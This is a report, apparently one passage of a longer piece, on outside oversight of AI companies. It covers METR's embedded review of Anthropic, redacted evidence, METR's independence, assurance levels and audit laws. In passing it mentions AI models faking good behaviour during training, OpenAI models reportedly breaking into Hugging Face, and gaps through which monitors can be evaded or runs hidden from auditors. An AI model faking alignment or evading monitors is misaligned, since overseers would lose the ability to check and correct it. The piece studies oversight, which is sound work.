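An overseer can't judge how open a review is from its publication terms alone. The review Anthropic had the most power over was published intact, while the assessment it could not block was published without much of its evidence. One likely reason is that the October review drew on a single report, while the assessment contained far more commercially sensitive material.

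Readers of the November assessment have to trust that the hidden evidence exists and that METR described it honestly. They also have to trust METR's interpretation of it, which is harder. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent reader might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence.

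In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She works at METR but was giving her own views. The November assessment fell short of her standard. METR partly accepted this, writing that the redactions made readers rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

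Cotra gives several reasons for publishing the evidence itself. Competitors can't easily share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents. Outside scientists have less to gain from fast AI progress than company employees do, and may want different standards. Publication also lets others judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one unnoticed.

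Her first reason is hard to apply to evidence about research speed. Overseers can use details that let another company copy a safety method, but publishing enough to copy a faster research process could bring forward the dangers METR is studying. McCandlish's defence is therefore stronger for the November assessment than for the examples of weak monitoring that Anthropic left out of its August report. Those examples might also help somebody evade the monitors, but Anthropic could publish how often and how badly the monitors failed without explaining how to repeat the failures.

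Cotra also doubts that verification is the right goal yet. She argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. She therefore thinks outsiders should spend more time generating new evidence, much as scientists do. She admits that METR's own work isn't completely open. Its report on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models explained the methods but did not include the prompts or code.

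### The dispute over METR's independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no and calls the comparison a lie.

The first objection is that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has disclosed these ties, and also that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

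Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges points out that the tokens are worth a lot of money.

METR's donors are a further concern. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation from which METR grew. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly cut its ties with the foundation, but Gyges notes that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

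Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting the financial part of that test than the operational part. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one donor or one company's free tokens would probably not force it to close. But its evaluators could not assess Anthropic's internal models without Anthropic's cooperation.

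METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. This difference in size matters more for some jobs than others. If all six embedded evaluators only read transcripts, at ten minutes each and eight hours a day, they would read 288 a day, or 5,760 in four weeks. A random sample of that size with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,900. Six people can't monitor everything Anthropic does, but they are enough to find a faulty argument in a risk report, or a hole in a monitoring system, as one person did in March.

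Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank examiner works for the government and has legal powers, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. The comparison with banking therefore fairly describes where the evaluators sit and what they can see, but not their authority. METR has said in the past that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

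Anthropic defends the arrangement partly by arguing that evaluators need expertise in how tests of advanced models go wrong, for example when a model fakes good behaviour during training. Few people have that expertise, and many of them have worked at AI companies or know people there. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave evaluators who are easier to mislead. The embedded team's right to publish also gives it some protection, because Anthropic would attract attention if it ended the arrangement after a critical report.

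METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its social ties or its promises. In May it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. In October it severely criticised the misalignment argument, and in November it thought the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not reached. A completely captured evaluator would not have published those judgements. But in every review of a risk report, METR agreed that the overall risk was low. That conclusion may well have been right each time, so the reviews can't show whether METR would say plainly that the risk was unacceptable when doing so could lead to its losing access.

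### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels measure how far a conclusion depends on trusting the company, so they can be used to describe such arrangements without judging the auditor's character.

- Level 1 covers time-limited audits of particular systems, in which the auditor relies on the company for much of the information. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and a sensible minimum for advanced AI.
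- Level 2 gives the auditor more access and less need to accept the company's statements. They propose it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 would require considerably stronger checks of the company's information, and is not yet feasible.
- Level 4 would involve continuous verification, designed to work even if the company was trying to deceive the auditor. It isn't feasible yet either.

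A company might claim that its monitor reads every internal run of its models. An auditor who relied mainly on the company would read a description of the monitor and interview the engineers. With more access, the auditor could choose runs and check whether they appear in the monitor's logs. But if the company supplied the list of runs, the auditor would not notice a run missing from both the list and the logs. To rule out deception, the auditor would need a record of computing activity that the company could not alter, and would have to account for all the activity in it.

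Employee-like access could take METR beyond a typical Level 1 audit, since its staff can look things up themselves. It is still far from Level 4, because they depend on systems that Anthropic runs and can change. The levels describe what the auditor can establish, which may be more than the public learns. In the November assessment, for example, METR had unusually good evidence but readers saw little of it.

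A high level doesn't make an auditor impartial, so Brundage and colleagues also make proposals about money and careers. A cap on one client's share of an auditor's fees wouldn't affect METR's ties to Anthropic, because METR charges no fees. Their proposals to disclose financial ties and require a waiting period between industry and audit jobs would address more of what Gyges describes.

For auditors who do charge, the Gujarat experiment supports paying a fixed fee from a common pool and not letting companies choose their own auditors. AI companies could contribute to such a pool, but someone outside them would have to assign the auditors. Few organisations can currently evaluate advanced models, so random assignment would make little difference until more could.

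### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, who may know of problems that an auditor has not been shown. When a developer releases a new model, it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require it to use any.

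New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

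A legal duty to have an audit removes one weakness of METR's arrangement, because a company can't stop being audited after a bad report, but it doesn't by itself remove the others. If developers could freely choose and pay their auditors, a reputation for leniency could bring an auditor more business, as it did in Gujarat before the reform.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days,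 and found no suitable evaluator. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.
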